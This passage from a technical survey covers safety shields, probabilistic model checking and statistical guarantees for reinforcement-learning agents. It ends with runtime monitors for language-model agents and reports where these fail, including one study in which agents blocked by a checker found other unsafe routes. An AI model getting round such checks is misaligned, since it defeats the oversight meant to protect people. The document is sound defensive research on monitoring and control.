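Allowing only one chase per run hardly helps, because most runs contain only one encounter. It also doubles the number of undecided states, since the model has to record whether the opponent has used its chase. Limiting how often the opponent chases brings the agent's collision probability under 0.2 without adding states. But if the real opponent chases in 40% of encounters, the collision probability is 0.225 and the guarantee fails.

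A limit therefore needs its own evidence. Physical limits, such as a vehicle's top speed, are usually easier to justify than assumptions about how often an opponent will attack. For observation attacks, the limit is ε, and an attacker who controls the sensor has no reason to stay within it.

The limits are also easy to get wrong. In Castro and D'Argenio's model of a robot in a field, the printed inequalities set a maximum for the probability that the robot moves as commanded, but no minimum above zero, so the worst case includes ground where commands never work. They write that q = 0 leaves only one possible set of probabilities, but on flat ground the printed inequalities still allow infinitely many, so they probably left out a condition.

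An engineer can find some of these mistakes by examining the worst case. The methods of Gross and colleagues and of He and Parker produce the adversary's strategy along with the probability, so the engineer can replay the strategy and judge whether a real opponent could use it. If it depends on something impossible, such as ground on which the agent's commands never have any effect, the engineer can rule that out in the model and repeat the calculation. If the strategy is possible, the engineer has found a way to make the agent fail that may never have occurred in training.

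## Does blocking dangerous actions give a stronger guarantee?

A shield that blocks dangerous actions can guarantee a limit on collisions whatever the agent has learned, as long as the model used to choose the blocked actions is correct. Model checking by itself only measures the risk of a finished policy, and if that risk is too high, the designer has to retrain the agent and check again. A shield checks every action before the agent takes it, so it can also protect an agent that is still learning.

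The second-best rule on the 2021 grid also blocked moves, but it did so based only on the next cell. A shield's list of allowed actions comes from an analysis of the whole model, including what could happen many steps later.

### Shields that allow no avoidable risk

The classical shield allows an action only if the agent can still be certain of avoiding a collision afterwards. The tutorial by Goodall and colleagues gives a simple way to find the states where this is possible:

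1. Start with all states except collisions.
2. Remove every state in which each available action might lead outside the remaining set.
3. Repeat step 2 until no more states drop out.

The shield then allows an action if all its possible outcomes are in the remaining set. In the dead-end corridor where the second-best rule failed, the procedure first removes the states in which the adversary has cornered the agent, then the states that lead there whatever the agent does. The shield therefore stops the agent from entering the corridor when the adversary is close enough to trap it.

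If the limit on collisions is zero, this shield guarantees that no policy can collide while the shield is on. It also never interferes with a policy that was already certain to avoid collisions.

The drawback of a classical shield is that it treats a one-in-a-million risk like a 50% risk. In many environments every useful action carries some risk, so the shield leaves the agent very few actions to choose from. In some environments, no state is entirely safe. Heck and colleagues extend the shield to these cases by allowing only the actions with the lowest achievable risk.

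### Allowing a little more risk

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a less strict rule. For each action, a model checker computes the lowest collision probability the agent can still achieve after taking it. Call this number val(a). The shield allows action a if

δ · val(a) ≤ the smallest val of any action in that state

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Suppose three actions have values of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows values up to 0.04, so it blocks only the third action. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest action, and with δ = 0 it allows everything.

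Because the rule is relative, the agent always has at least one action left, even in a very dangerous state. But if the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action with any risk, unless δ is zero.

Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on Pac-Man, a game in which the player collects dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts. To model the ghosts, they watched each one in small mazes and counted how often it took each turn for a given approximate position of Pac-Man. If a ghost turned left in 80 out of 100 similar situations, the model gives that turn a probability of 0.8.

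The model doesn't track which dots remain, since they don't affect the danger. This cut one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². To keep the work manageable, Storm calculated only ten steps ahead and processed the model in pieces of roughly a million states. The largest maze still took five and a half hours.

The table gives averages over 300 training episodes.

| Maze | Ghosts | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Score without shield | Score with shield |
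|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

In a simulated warehouse with other moving forklifts, shielding (blocking dangerous actions) at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 16% to 71%. These improvements were large, but the agents used for comparison were weak. The Pac-Man learner's only inputs were the distance to the nearest dot and two warnings about nearby ghosts.

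Pac-Man rarely or never won against three or four ghosts. Jansen and colleagues explain that looking ten steps ahead is not enough to keep the ghosts from surrounding it. Another possible cause is that they calculated the risk from each ghost separately and then combined the results. A player in a corridor between two ghosts can escape from either one by running towards the other, so both risks look low even though the player is trapped.

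### How acceptable risks add up

Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can still cause a violation with high probability. The value of an action assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from then on, but the shield does not force it to.

An example from Heck and colleagues shows the problem. Suppose the agent must keep its collision probability at or below 20%. At two places, it can take either a shortcut with a 10% risk or a detour with none. It then reaches a crossing with an unavoidable 10% risk.

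| Route | Collision probability |
|---|---|
| Two detours | 0.1 |
| One shortcut and one detour | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 |
| Two shortcuts | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271 |

At the first shortcut, the lowest achievable risk is 0.19 if the agent takes it and 0.1 if it doesn't. An agent that survives to the second shortcut faces the same two risks there. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows both shortcuts because 0.5 × 0.19 is less than 0.1. Taking both breaks the limit, even though either one alone is acceptable. With ten shortcuts before the crossing, the shield would allow all ten, and the collision probability could reach 0.686.

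Changing δ does not help. The shield blocks every shortcut when δ is 0.53 or above, even though taking one would be fine, and allows them all when δ is 0.52 or below. To allow either shortcut but not both, a shield needs a record of what the agent did earlier.

### Why no shield can do everything

Adding memory solves the problem in this example, but Heck and colleagues proved that no shield can both keep every policy within a probability limit and leave every safe policy unchanged.

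Suppose the limit on collision probability is 0.5 and a fair coin sends the agent left or right. On each side, the agent can choose a harmless action or one that always causes a collision. A policy that chooses the dangerous action only on the left collides with probability 0.5, as does one that chooses it only on the right, so both are safe under this limit. A shield that blocks neither policy must allow the dangerous action on both sides, so it also allows a policy that always chooses that action and always collides.

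The shield's only input is the side where the agent ended up, so it cannot distinguish these policies. Adding a random first step extends the proof to any other limit between 0 and 1. The problem does not occur at a limit of 0, where none of the three policies is safe.

A designer who has the complete policy can avoid this problem by computing the policy's collision probability in advance, but a shield has to work for any policy, including one that is still changing.

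### Keeping a budget for risk

Since no shield can have both properties, Heck and colleagues designed several that give up part of one. Their optimistic shield adds up the extra risk the agent has taken so far:

extra risk = Σ (probability of getting this far) × (lowest risk after the chosen action − lowest risk before it)

In the shortcut example, the lowest possible risk is 0.1 and the limit is 0.2, which leaves a budget of 0.1. The first shortcut uses 0.09 of it. The second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, which is more than the remaining 0.01, so the shield blocks it and the total risk stays at 0.19.

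The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it cannot guarantee that the agent stays within the limit. It counts only the risks on the path the agent took and assumes safe behaviour everywhere else. In the coin example, the dangerous action uses exactly the budget of 0.5 whichever side comes up, so the shield allows it in both cases.

The pessimistic shield guarantees that the risk stays within the limit because it assumes the most dangerous behaviour on all other paths. In the shortcut example, the highest possible risk is 0.271, and the agent must lower this by at least 0.071 before it may take any avoidable risk. The shield therefore blocks the first shortcut. The detour lowers the highest possible risk to 0.19, so the shield then allows the second shortcut. In the coin example, however, it blocks the dangerous action on both sides, although allowing it on one would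 be safe.

A saturated shield guarantees the limit, and allowing any further policy would break that guarantee. There are usually many such shields. In the coin example, one allows the dangerous action only on the left, and another only on the right. Heck and colleagues proved that saturated shields always exist, but they have no general algorithm for building one.

They instead build shields that approach saturation step by step. The offline version starts by allowing only the safest actions and then goes through a log of the agent's past behaviour. For each logged choice, it calculates the highest risk that any policy could reach if the shield allowed that choice too. It adds the choice if this risk is within the limit. A useless choice early in the log can therefore raise the risk so much that adding a useful one later would exceed the limit.

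The online version needs no log. It blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, then decides after the episode whether to allow it in future. Updating during an episode would break the guarantee. In the coin example, a shield that started with no risky choices and updated mid-episode would allow the dangerous action on whichever side the agent reached.

The guarantee applies to each episode separately. With a limit of 5%, an agent could still have a 99.4% chance of at least one collision in 100 episodes.

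The next table shows results for agents trained without regard to safety, with a limit of 0.2. The δ-shield variant used here compares risks by their difference instead of their ratio. In all four tasks, some policy has no risk, so the ratio version behaved just like the classical shield. "Allowed" means the share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged.

| Task | Risk without shield | Allowed by classical shield | δ-shield: risk | δ-shield: allowed | Offline shield: risk | Offline shield: allowed |
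|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 0.125 | 2.0% | 0.125 | 73.5% | 0.125 | 96.8% |
| Power management | 0.479 | 77.1% | 0.479 | 100% | 0.097 | 90.8% |
| Small drone delivery | 0.240 | 20.7% | 0.240 | 100% | 0.200 | 65.6% |
| Large drone delivery | 0.912 | 16.0% | 0.139 | 91.5% | 0.200 | 74.3% |

The δ-shield did better than the offline shield on the large drone task, but it did not guarantee staying within the limit, and it broke the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations of task, agent and limit. The online shield was usually only slightly stricter than the offline one. The pessimistic shield was about as strict as the classical shield, and the optimistic one was no better than the δ-shield.

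Whether a shield remembered the agent's history often made a large difference. On the small drone task, an offline shield without memory allowed only 23.9% of the agent's choices. On power management, the shield without memory allowed slightly more choices than the one with memory, probably because what it learns about a state applies to every path that leads there.

All these shields require exact transition probabilities.

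### Handing control to a backup policy

RECREG, Goodall and Belardinelli's method, can also work with estimated risks. When the agent's reward-seeking task policy proposes an action, RECREG checks the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then follows a backup policy trained for safety. If the probability is below the limit for the current step, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

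The risk limits for the individual steps must add up to no more than the overall limit. An overall limit of 5% over 100 steps could allow 0.05% per step. Goodall and Belardinelli find that an even split is usually too cautious. They suggest starting with the overall limit and subtracting only each step's immediate risk.

Their safety theorem also requires the backup policy alone to meet the overall limit from the start. As stated, these conditions are not quite enough. Suppose the overall limit is 0.2 over two steps, with a limit of 0.1 for each step. The first step has an unavoidable risk of 0.15, so the backup policy takes over but cannot reduce the risk. On the second step, the backup policy would choose a harmless action, but the shield allows the task policy's action because its risk of 0.09 is under the step limit. The total risk is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.09 = 0.2265, which exceeds the overall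 limit. The guarantee holds if the step limits and the backup policy's initial risk add up to no more than the overall limit. In particular, it holds when the backup policy can avoid violations entirely.

RECREG has three versions. The exact version is given the transition probabilities, so its guarantee applies from the first episode. The model-based version estimates them by counting what happened after each action. The model-free version learns the risk of each action directly, without a model, much as Q-learning learns rewards.

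All three versions assume that serious danger shows up within a fixed number of steps H. That assumption is reasonable for a car that can no longer brake in time, but less so for slow damage that might cause a failure much later.

The model-based guarantee also needs a lot of data. The number of visits required for each combination of state and action grows with the number of states and with the square of the ratio of H to the permitted error. A grid with 1,228 states, H = 10 and an error of 0.01 would require over a billion visits to each combination, before constant and logarithmic factors. The bound is probably far too pessimistic for a grid, where each move has few possible outcomes, but the agent would still have to try the dangerous actions before the guarantee applied.

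In experiments, the model-based and model-free versions reached the required safety level in almost all tasks by the end of training. Most of the shortfalls were in larger state spaces. Goodall and Belardinelli also compared the exact version with ProbShield, a 2025 method that divides the permitted risk among the possible next states.

| Task | Required safety | RECREG: reward | RECREG: safety | ProbShield: reward | ProbShield: safety |
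|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media Streaming | 96% | −21.4 | 95.1% | −26.0 | 99.0% |
| Bridge Crossing | 95% | 1.00 | 100% | 0.93 | 97.8% |
| Colour Bomb V2 | 99% | 26.3 | 99.7% | 19.0 | 98.5% |
| Mini Pacman | 99% | 0.995 | 99.7% | 0.966 | 99.3% |

Goodall and Belardinelli say the two results just below the required level are within measurement error. RECREG earned more reward than ProbShield in every task, even though ProbShield can in theory find the best policy under the overall limit. The researchers attribute this to ProbShield's more complicated set of actions, which makes learning harder. In Mini Pacman, RECREG was also safer and earned more reward than Q-learning with a fixed penalty.

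### When the opponent changes

A shield that is valid against one opponent can fail against another. In the earlier four-state example, an opponent that chased instead of patrolling raised the collision probability from 0.125 to 0.375. A shield built for the patrolling opponent, with a collision probability limit of 0.2, would not intervene, so if the opponent started chasing, the agent would exceed the limit even with the shield on. Jansen and colleagues' shield has the same weakness because its ghost model comes from past behaviour.

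One solution is to build the shield from a game in which the opponent may choose any permitted move. *Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) does this for a network of five computers, where an attacker and a defender take turns. The attacker can spread from one computer to another or destroy computers it has entered. The defender can detect intrusions, isolate computers and repair them. It must keep at least three computers running and never let the database and its backup be in trouble at the same time.

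Their program works backwards from positions that break these rules. It marks a position where the attacker moves next as lost for the defender if at least one permitted move leads to a lost position, and a position where the defender moves next if every permitted move does. Once no more positions can be marked, the defender can stay in unmarked positions forever against any permitted attacker, and the shield allows only moves that lead to them. If the starting position is marked, no defence exists. In the version of the game where the attacker can destroy at most twice, 23,730 of the 150,000 positions are safe, including the starting one.

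The guarantee depends on the limits placed on the attacker. Hsain and Almuhammadi proved that removing a limit never enlarges the set of safe positions. They then trained an attacker and a defender against each other to test how well the shielded defender did in practice.

| Network | Safe positions | Defender's actions allowed | Clean computers on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23,730 | 71.8% | 53.9% |
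| Unlimited destruction | 20,526 | 46.3% | 47.5% |
| More connections | 23,310 | 70.7% | 22.7% |
| One forgotten connection removed | 23,858 | 73.3% | 80.7% |

Guarding against unlimited destruction reduced the share of allowed actions by about a third. The starting position was safe in every version, but the defender kept only 22.7% of computers clean in one version and 80.7% in another. A defender can meet its safety requirement and still do its job badly, just as the grid agent survived without reaching the goal.

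The method requires certainty, turn-taking and predictable results for every move. On the 2021 grid, if both sides move at once, no first move is certain to avoid an adversary that can go anywhere, so a shield that required certainty would block every first move. A shield with a probability limit could instead use worst-case values from a stochastic game, but it would still have to track accumulated risk.

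### Taking the shield away

An agent trained behind a shield may be unsafe without it. Suppose moving right causes a collision, and the shield always replaces this move with a detour worth 20 points. If the learning program records the result under the move the agent proposed, the Q-value of moving right rises towards 20. Without the shield, the agent may move right and crash.

According to Goodall and Belardinelli, an earlier method, Recovery RL, records results this way. If the program instead records them under the detour, the Q-value of moving right keeps its initial value, which may also be too high.

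RECREG deals with this by giving every blocked action a value of 0. Its convergence proof assumes that rewards are never negative, so a blocked action can't have a higher value than an allowed one. On the 2021 grid, where rewards can be negative, the designer would have to choose a value below 0 for blocked actions.

Without blocking, even a well-trained agent could take dangerous actions through random exploration or in states it has rarely visited. RECREG's limits can also depend on how much of the risk budget remains. Without them, the agent could take a series of small risks that add up.

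Jansen and colleagues say that their shield guides the agent during exploration "or as long as the shield is used". The safety theorems of Heck and colleagues and of Goodall and Belardinelli also cover only shielded agents, and the main RECREG results come from training with the shield on. Before removing a shield, a designer should therefore build the Markov chain induced by the unshielded policy and compute its collision probability. Keeping the shield will often be easier, since even the slowest one Heck and colleagues tested could check about 700 choices per second.

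## What can be guaranteed when the model is unknown or too large?

Weaker guarantees are still possible in both cases. When a model has too many states, a program can group them into regions and compute an upper bound on the probability of failure. When the transition probabilities are unknown, a program can use samples instead, and the guarantee then holds with a stated confidence, such as 95%. Whether it still holds if an opponent changes its behaviour depends on what the designer sampled.

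### Grouping states into regions

A car's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so no program can list its states one by one. In 2020, Edoardo Bacci and David Parker published a method for handling such states when a neural network controls the agent. It divides the states into regions, works out which regions the agent can reach from each one, and passes the result to a probabilistic model checker. The 2020 version handled networks that always choose the same action in a given state, and a 2022 version added networks that choose at random.

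Suppose a robot is between 4 and 8 metres from a moving obstacle. Its network brakes with probability 0.95 at 4 metres, falling steadily to 0.70 at 8 metres. If the robot brakes, it is safe on the next step. Otherwise, it has a 20% chance of collision. The collision probability is then 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 at 4 metres and 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.06 at 8 metres. In the model, the whole region has a collision probability interval of 0.01 to 0.06.

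To find such an interval, the program must bound the network's output over the whole region, since testing a few points could miss the worst one. It can do this one neuron at a time. If a neuron computes 2x − y + 1 and replaces negative results with 0, and if x lies between 0 and 1 and y between 0 and 2, its output lies between 0 and 3. The next layer takes that interval as its input. These intervals tend to become too wide because the calculation ignores that neurons share inputs. The 2022 version used mixed-integer linear programming, an optimisation method for problems that combine continuous quantities with yes-or-no choices, to get tighter intervals.

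Let U_k(R) be the upper bound on the probability of a collision within k steps from anywhere in region R. It is always 1 for a collision region, and U_0 is 0 for every other region. For those other regions, each further step gives

U_{k+1}(R) = max over p of Σ p(R′) · U_k(R′)

where the sum runs over the possible next regions R′, and p can be any set of probabilities that fits the intervals for R. Every real state in R has transition probabilities that fit, so its collision probability cannot exceed this maximum. The same argument applies at each step, which makes the bound valid for any number of steps.

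The bound can be far above the true risk. If the robot passes through the region ten times, the bound on the collision probability is 0.06 per pass and 0.46 in total. If the robot is 4 metres away on every pass, the true total is below 0.10. Splitting the region at 6 metres would lower the bound for the nearer half to 0.035 per pass and 0.30 in total.

But splitting takes much more computation as the number of variables grows. With ten slices per variable, two variables give 100 regions. An agent and an opponent that each have a position and a velocity in two dimensions need eight variables, which give 100 million regions. Bacci and Parker's test problems, such as a bouncing ball, an inverted pendulum and adaptive cruise control, had only a few variables.

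Another way to reduce the model's size is to restrict the agent to a simple policy and check only the states that remain reachable. Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026), in *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, had language models write short lists of rules for an agent and checked them with PRISM. For a Pac-Man game of length 100, they could not build the full model, but PRISM could check the 14.1 million states that remained under a rule list. However, none of the rule lists kept the probability of being caught below the limit of 0.56 at that length.

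### Testing a finished policy

If the policy is finished, a designer can get a guarantee without any model by running it many times and counting failures. Suppose k of N independent runs fail. The upper limit ε on the failure probability, with confidence 1 − β, is the solution of

β = Σ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N − i), summed from i = 0 to k

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The right-hand side is the probability of seeing at most k failures if the true failure probability is ε. With 5 failures in 1,000 runs and β = 0.05, the solution is about 0.0105. The designer can then state with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1.05%.

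This calculation works for any number of states and for neural networks of any size, but it needs many runs when failures are rare. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy fails at most once in a million runs takes about three million runs without a failure.

It also covers only the policy that produced the runs. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, extended the guarantee to a new policy that has never run. The probability of any particular run is a product of three kinds of factors: the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each resulting state. Suppose the new policy never makes an action more than α times as likely as the old one does. Over T steps, no run can become more than α^T times as likely, and adding up all the runs that fail gives

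ε_new ≤ ε_old · α^T

The environment's probabilities can remain unknown because they are the same for both policies and cancel out. To enforce the limit on α, the program replaces the new policy's action probabilities at each step with the closest ones that satisfy the limit.

Cloete and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal in time without entering a hazard. About 10,000 runs of a cautious policy gave an upper limit of 0.9% on the probability of failure, with a one-in-ten-million chance that the limit was wrong. They then changed the policy to make the robot faster. With α = 1.12 and at most 21 steps, the robot reached the goal about 2% sooner, but the limit rose to 10%. With α = 1.25, the limit rose to about 100%, which guarantees nothing.

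The actual risk grew much less. From 1,000 test runs at each setting, Cloete and colleagues estimated an upper limit of around 2.5% over this whole range. Much of that figure reflects the smaller number of runs, since even 1,000 runs without a failure would give 1.6% at the same confidence. Even at α = 100, a policy trained with the restriction stayed at about 2.5% and took 14% fewer steps than the cautious one. A policy trained without regard to the hazard took 19% fewer steps but failed much more often.

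Long tasks leave almost no room to change the policy. If the robot had 100 steps, keeping the limit at 10% would require α to be at most 1.024. The new policy could then take an action at most 51.2% of the time if the old policy took it half the time.

### Learning the transition probabilities

A designer can also use runs to estimate a model's transition probabilities, which a model checker can then use to assess other policies. In the earlier four-state example, an agent close to a patrolling opponent reached the goal with probability 0.7, collided with probability 0.1 and otherwise returned to the previous state. Suppose the designer does not know these probabilities but has watched 1,000 such encounters, which led to 700 successes, 100 collisions and 200 returns.

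A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, states that an observed share is within

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the true probability, except with probability δ, where n is the number of observations. There are three outcomes, so the designer divides the permitted 5% error among them and uses δ = 0.05/3. The formula then gives 0.049, so the collision probability lies between 0.051 and 0.149.

The worst case within all three intervals, found as in the earlier example with uncertain probabilities, has a collision probability of 0.149 and a return probability of 0.2. In that case, the agent eventually collides with probability 0.149 / 0.8, or about 0.186. Rounding up, the designer can state with 95% confidence that the agent collides with probability at most 0.187. The true value is 0.125. With 10,000 encounters, the upper bound would fall to 0.145.

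For a single policy, counting failed runs is more efficient. The 1,000 encounters come from about 800 complete runs, and 100 collisions in 800 runs give a limit of roughly 0.146.

More states require more data because the agent has to visit each of them, but dividing the permitted error among more intervals widens each one surprisingly little. With 1,000 such states and 1,000 observations of each, the half-width of every interval grows from 0.049 to 0.076.

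### Learning a game from samples

He and Parker's algorithm for learning two-player games from experience uses the same idea. It is given the states, the moves and the possible transitions, but not their probabilities. For each state and pair of moves, it bounds the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities.

These errors build up over time. After h steps, the estimated probabilities of being in each state can be wrong by up to h times the largest one-step error. Over a game of H steps, the expected reward can therefore be wrong by at most

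½ · R · H² · (largest one-step error)

where R is the largest reward for one step. The algorithm keeps sampling until this is at most a quarter of the accuracy ε that the user asked for. With H = 10, R = 1 and ε = 0.2, the one-step error has to fall to 0.001. In a game with four states and four pairs of moves, that takes roughly 90 million visits to each combination.

He and Parker proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, the number of sampled runs grows no faster than

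R² H⁴ |S|² |A| / (p ε²)

Here |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of pairs of moves. The number p measures how reliably the learner can steer the game to the combination that is hardest to reach, and must be above zero. For the 2021 grid, with 1,228 states, 16 pairs of moves and 100 steps, this expression is about 6 × 10¹⁶ for ε = 0.2, even if p is 1. The real requirement may be lower, but the growth with the length of the game, H, appears to be real, since the number of samples in experiments grew as H to the power 3.94, close to the 4 in the theorem.

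The six test games were very small. A traffic-merging game with a limit of five steps took 6.9 million sampled runs. A game that required coordinated moves before any reward took 43 million, while choosing moves at random would have taken 730 million. The algorithm needs fewer samples because it plans both players' moves to reach combinations it has rarely seen. It makes these plans using the least favourable probabilities that still fit the data. It found strategies with the correct value in every game that had an exact equilibrium.

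This kind of learning suits settings with an adversary because the learner finds out from samples what each pair of moves leads to, without assuming how the opponent chooses its moves. A strategy computed for the worst case therefore remains valid if the opponent starts to play differently. However, the learner has to control both sides during training.

### Drivers, pedestrians and bridges

Models built for real applications often describe ordinary behaviour. In 2019, Maxime Bouton and colleagues used probabilistic model checking to train a simulated self-driving car at an intersection with several other road users. For each action, they computed the highest probability with which the car could meet its safety requirement, and they let the car choose only actions for which this probability was above a threshold. The car crossed more efficiently than one that followed hand-written rules.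 The other road users followed a probabilistic traffic model, and none was trying to cause a crash. As with the shields that judge one action at a time, the risks accepted for individual actions could still add up.

In 2018, Junges, Jansen and colleagues, in *Model Checking For Safe Navigation Among Humans*, used a model learned from people walking through a virtual environment. The people had to follow a path, avoid obstacles and pick up litter. The model gives each possible movement i a score q_i, based on the nearest object of each kind, and converts the scores into probabilities:

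P(i) = e^(q_i/τ) / Σ e^(q_j/τ)

The number τ controls how predictable the person is. If turning left, going straight and turning right have scores of 1, 0.9 and 0.8, then τ = 0.1 gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With τ = 1, all three are close to a third.

Sometimes the data do not determine what a person will do, for example when two obstacles are equally close. Junges and colleagues left these cases open and let a second player in a stochastic game resolve them in the way worst for the robot. That player controls only the choices the data leave open, so it cannot make the person chase the robot.

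For an eight-by-eight grid, they removed this ambiguity and compared robot strategies. One had a 0.92 probability of reaching the other side without a crash within 10 steps, and 0.93 within 30 steps. A more patient strategy had probabilities of 0.90 and 0.99. The full game was much harder to analyse. On an 11-by-11 grid, it had 74 million states, and finding a good strategy took 70 hours.

Model checking also exposed problems in the model of the person. On a larger grid, the simulated walkers usually took more than 30 steps to cross because they wandered, and they often had a substantial probability of leaving the grid. A robot strategy that is safe around these walkers may therefore not be safe around real people.

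Bridge maintenance involves random decay but no opponent. In a 2026 study also titled *COOL-MC*, Gross trained a neural network to maintain three bridges for 20 years on a limited budget. Under the trained policy, the probability that at least one bridge fails is 3.55%, although the model allows a policy with no failures. Storm computed this figure from an induced chain with about 227,000 transitions, compared with 51 million in the full model.

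Gross took some of the decay rates from an earlier study of bridge cables and constructed the rest, so 3.55% is not an estimate for real bridges. The comparison with 0% still shows that training on rewards missed a safer policy.

One reason seems to be that the network neglects maintenance towards the end of the plan, because a bridge collapse after year 20 does not affect its reward. In a further test, Gross made the network act as if it were always in the last four years of the plan, and the failure probability rose to 7.5%. A guarantee with a time limit would not cover the resulting risk of collapse after that limit.

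### Language-model agents

In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses the actions, such as calling a software tool or moving a robot. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and found no system that formally guarantees the safety of an agent's plan as a whole. Blocking individual actions does not always make the whole task safe. In one study they describe, a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes.

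A guarantee can also fail because the requirement was stated incorrectly. On one benchmark, language models translated instructions into a formal planning language with the correct meaning only 25% to 34% of the time. If a requirement is mistranslated, a model checker would verify the wrong property.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) learns a Markov chain from logs of an agent's behaviour. It reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, then counts the transitions, adding one to the count of every physically possible transition. While the agent works, PRISM computes the probability that the agent will stay safe. If this falls below a threshold, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

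The table shows results for a simulated household robot run by GPT-4o-mini, with a threshold of 0.9.

| Monitor's response | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warn the agent | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop the agent | 2.6% | 10.4% |

The warnings helped a lot, but the probabilities behind them are rough. They were estimated from 30 recorded runs per task, and by Hoeffding's inequality such an estimate can be off by about 0.25 at 95% confidence. Wang and colleagues calculate that certifying the household models to within 0.1 would take between 530 and 100,000 runs. The chain also describes the agent without the monitor, and the agent behaves differently when it receives warnings.

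On a self-driving system that does not use a language model, the same monitor warned of one collision 38.7 seconds in advance, but only at a threshold that also triggered false alarms in every safe test scenario. At a threshold with no false alarms, it warned of that collision 12.6 seconds in advance and of another only 0.3 seconds in advance.

Arya and colleagues have the language model write its list of rules in advance, so they don't have to predict what it will do. PRISM checks the list on each new map before the agent may use it. If the list fails, the language model receives a description of where and why, and revises it. On their grids, the agent has to visit three goals while an obstacle patrols a fixed route, and each move has a 30% chance of slipping sideways.

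Rule lists written by Claude Haiku 5.5 passed the check on 91% of new random maps, compared with 77% for policies trained by reinforcement learning. When a list fails, the program rejects it and looks for another, so the failure does not put the agent at risk. Checking a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds, while producing a new one took more than 13 minutes.

The requirements were lenient. The agent had to avoid the obstacle with probability at least 0.7 on the way to each goal, which would allow a collision probability of 0.3 on each of three legs, and up to 0.9 overall if the collisions happened in different runs. The guarantee also assumes that the obstacle keeps to its route.

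### If the adversary changes after sampling

The collision limit of 0.187 holds only while the opponent keeps patrolling. If the opponent starts to chase the agent, the collision probability rises to 0.375. More data from encounters with a patrolling opponent would only narrow the interval around an estimate that no longer applies.

Training the agent can itself change the environment's probabilities. If a designer makes the agent faster and a learning opponent responds to the new policy, those probabilities no longer cancel in Cloete and colleagues' formula. Their theorem allows for small changes. If the agent's policy stays the same and no transition becomes more than 5% more likely, the limit of 0.9% rises to at most 2.5% over 21 steps. But a chasing opponent makes a collision three times as likely at each encounter, and with a factor of three per step the limit exceeds 100% after five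 steps. If the opponent does something it never did before, the formula gives no limit.

A designer can prepare for this by sampling the results of each opponent move separately and leaving the choice between moves open. Suppose the designer watches 1,000 encounters with a patrolling opponent and 1,000 with a chasing one. Dividing the 5% error among six intervals gives a worst-case collision probability of 0.441. This is more than twice the earlier limit, but it holds for an opponent that patrols, chases or switches between the two at any time. The designer must think of chasing in advance and stage those encounters, probably in a simulator, where the results depend on how well the simulator matches reality.
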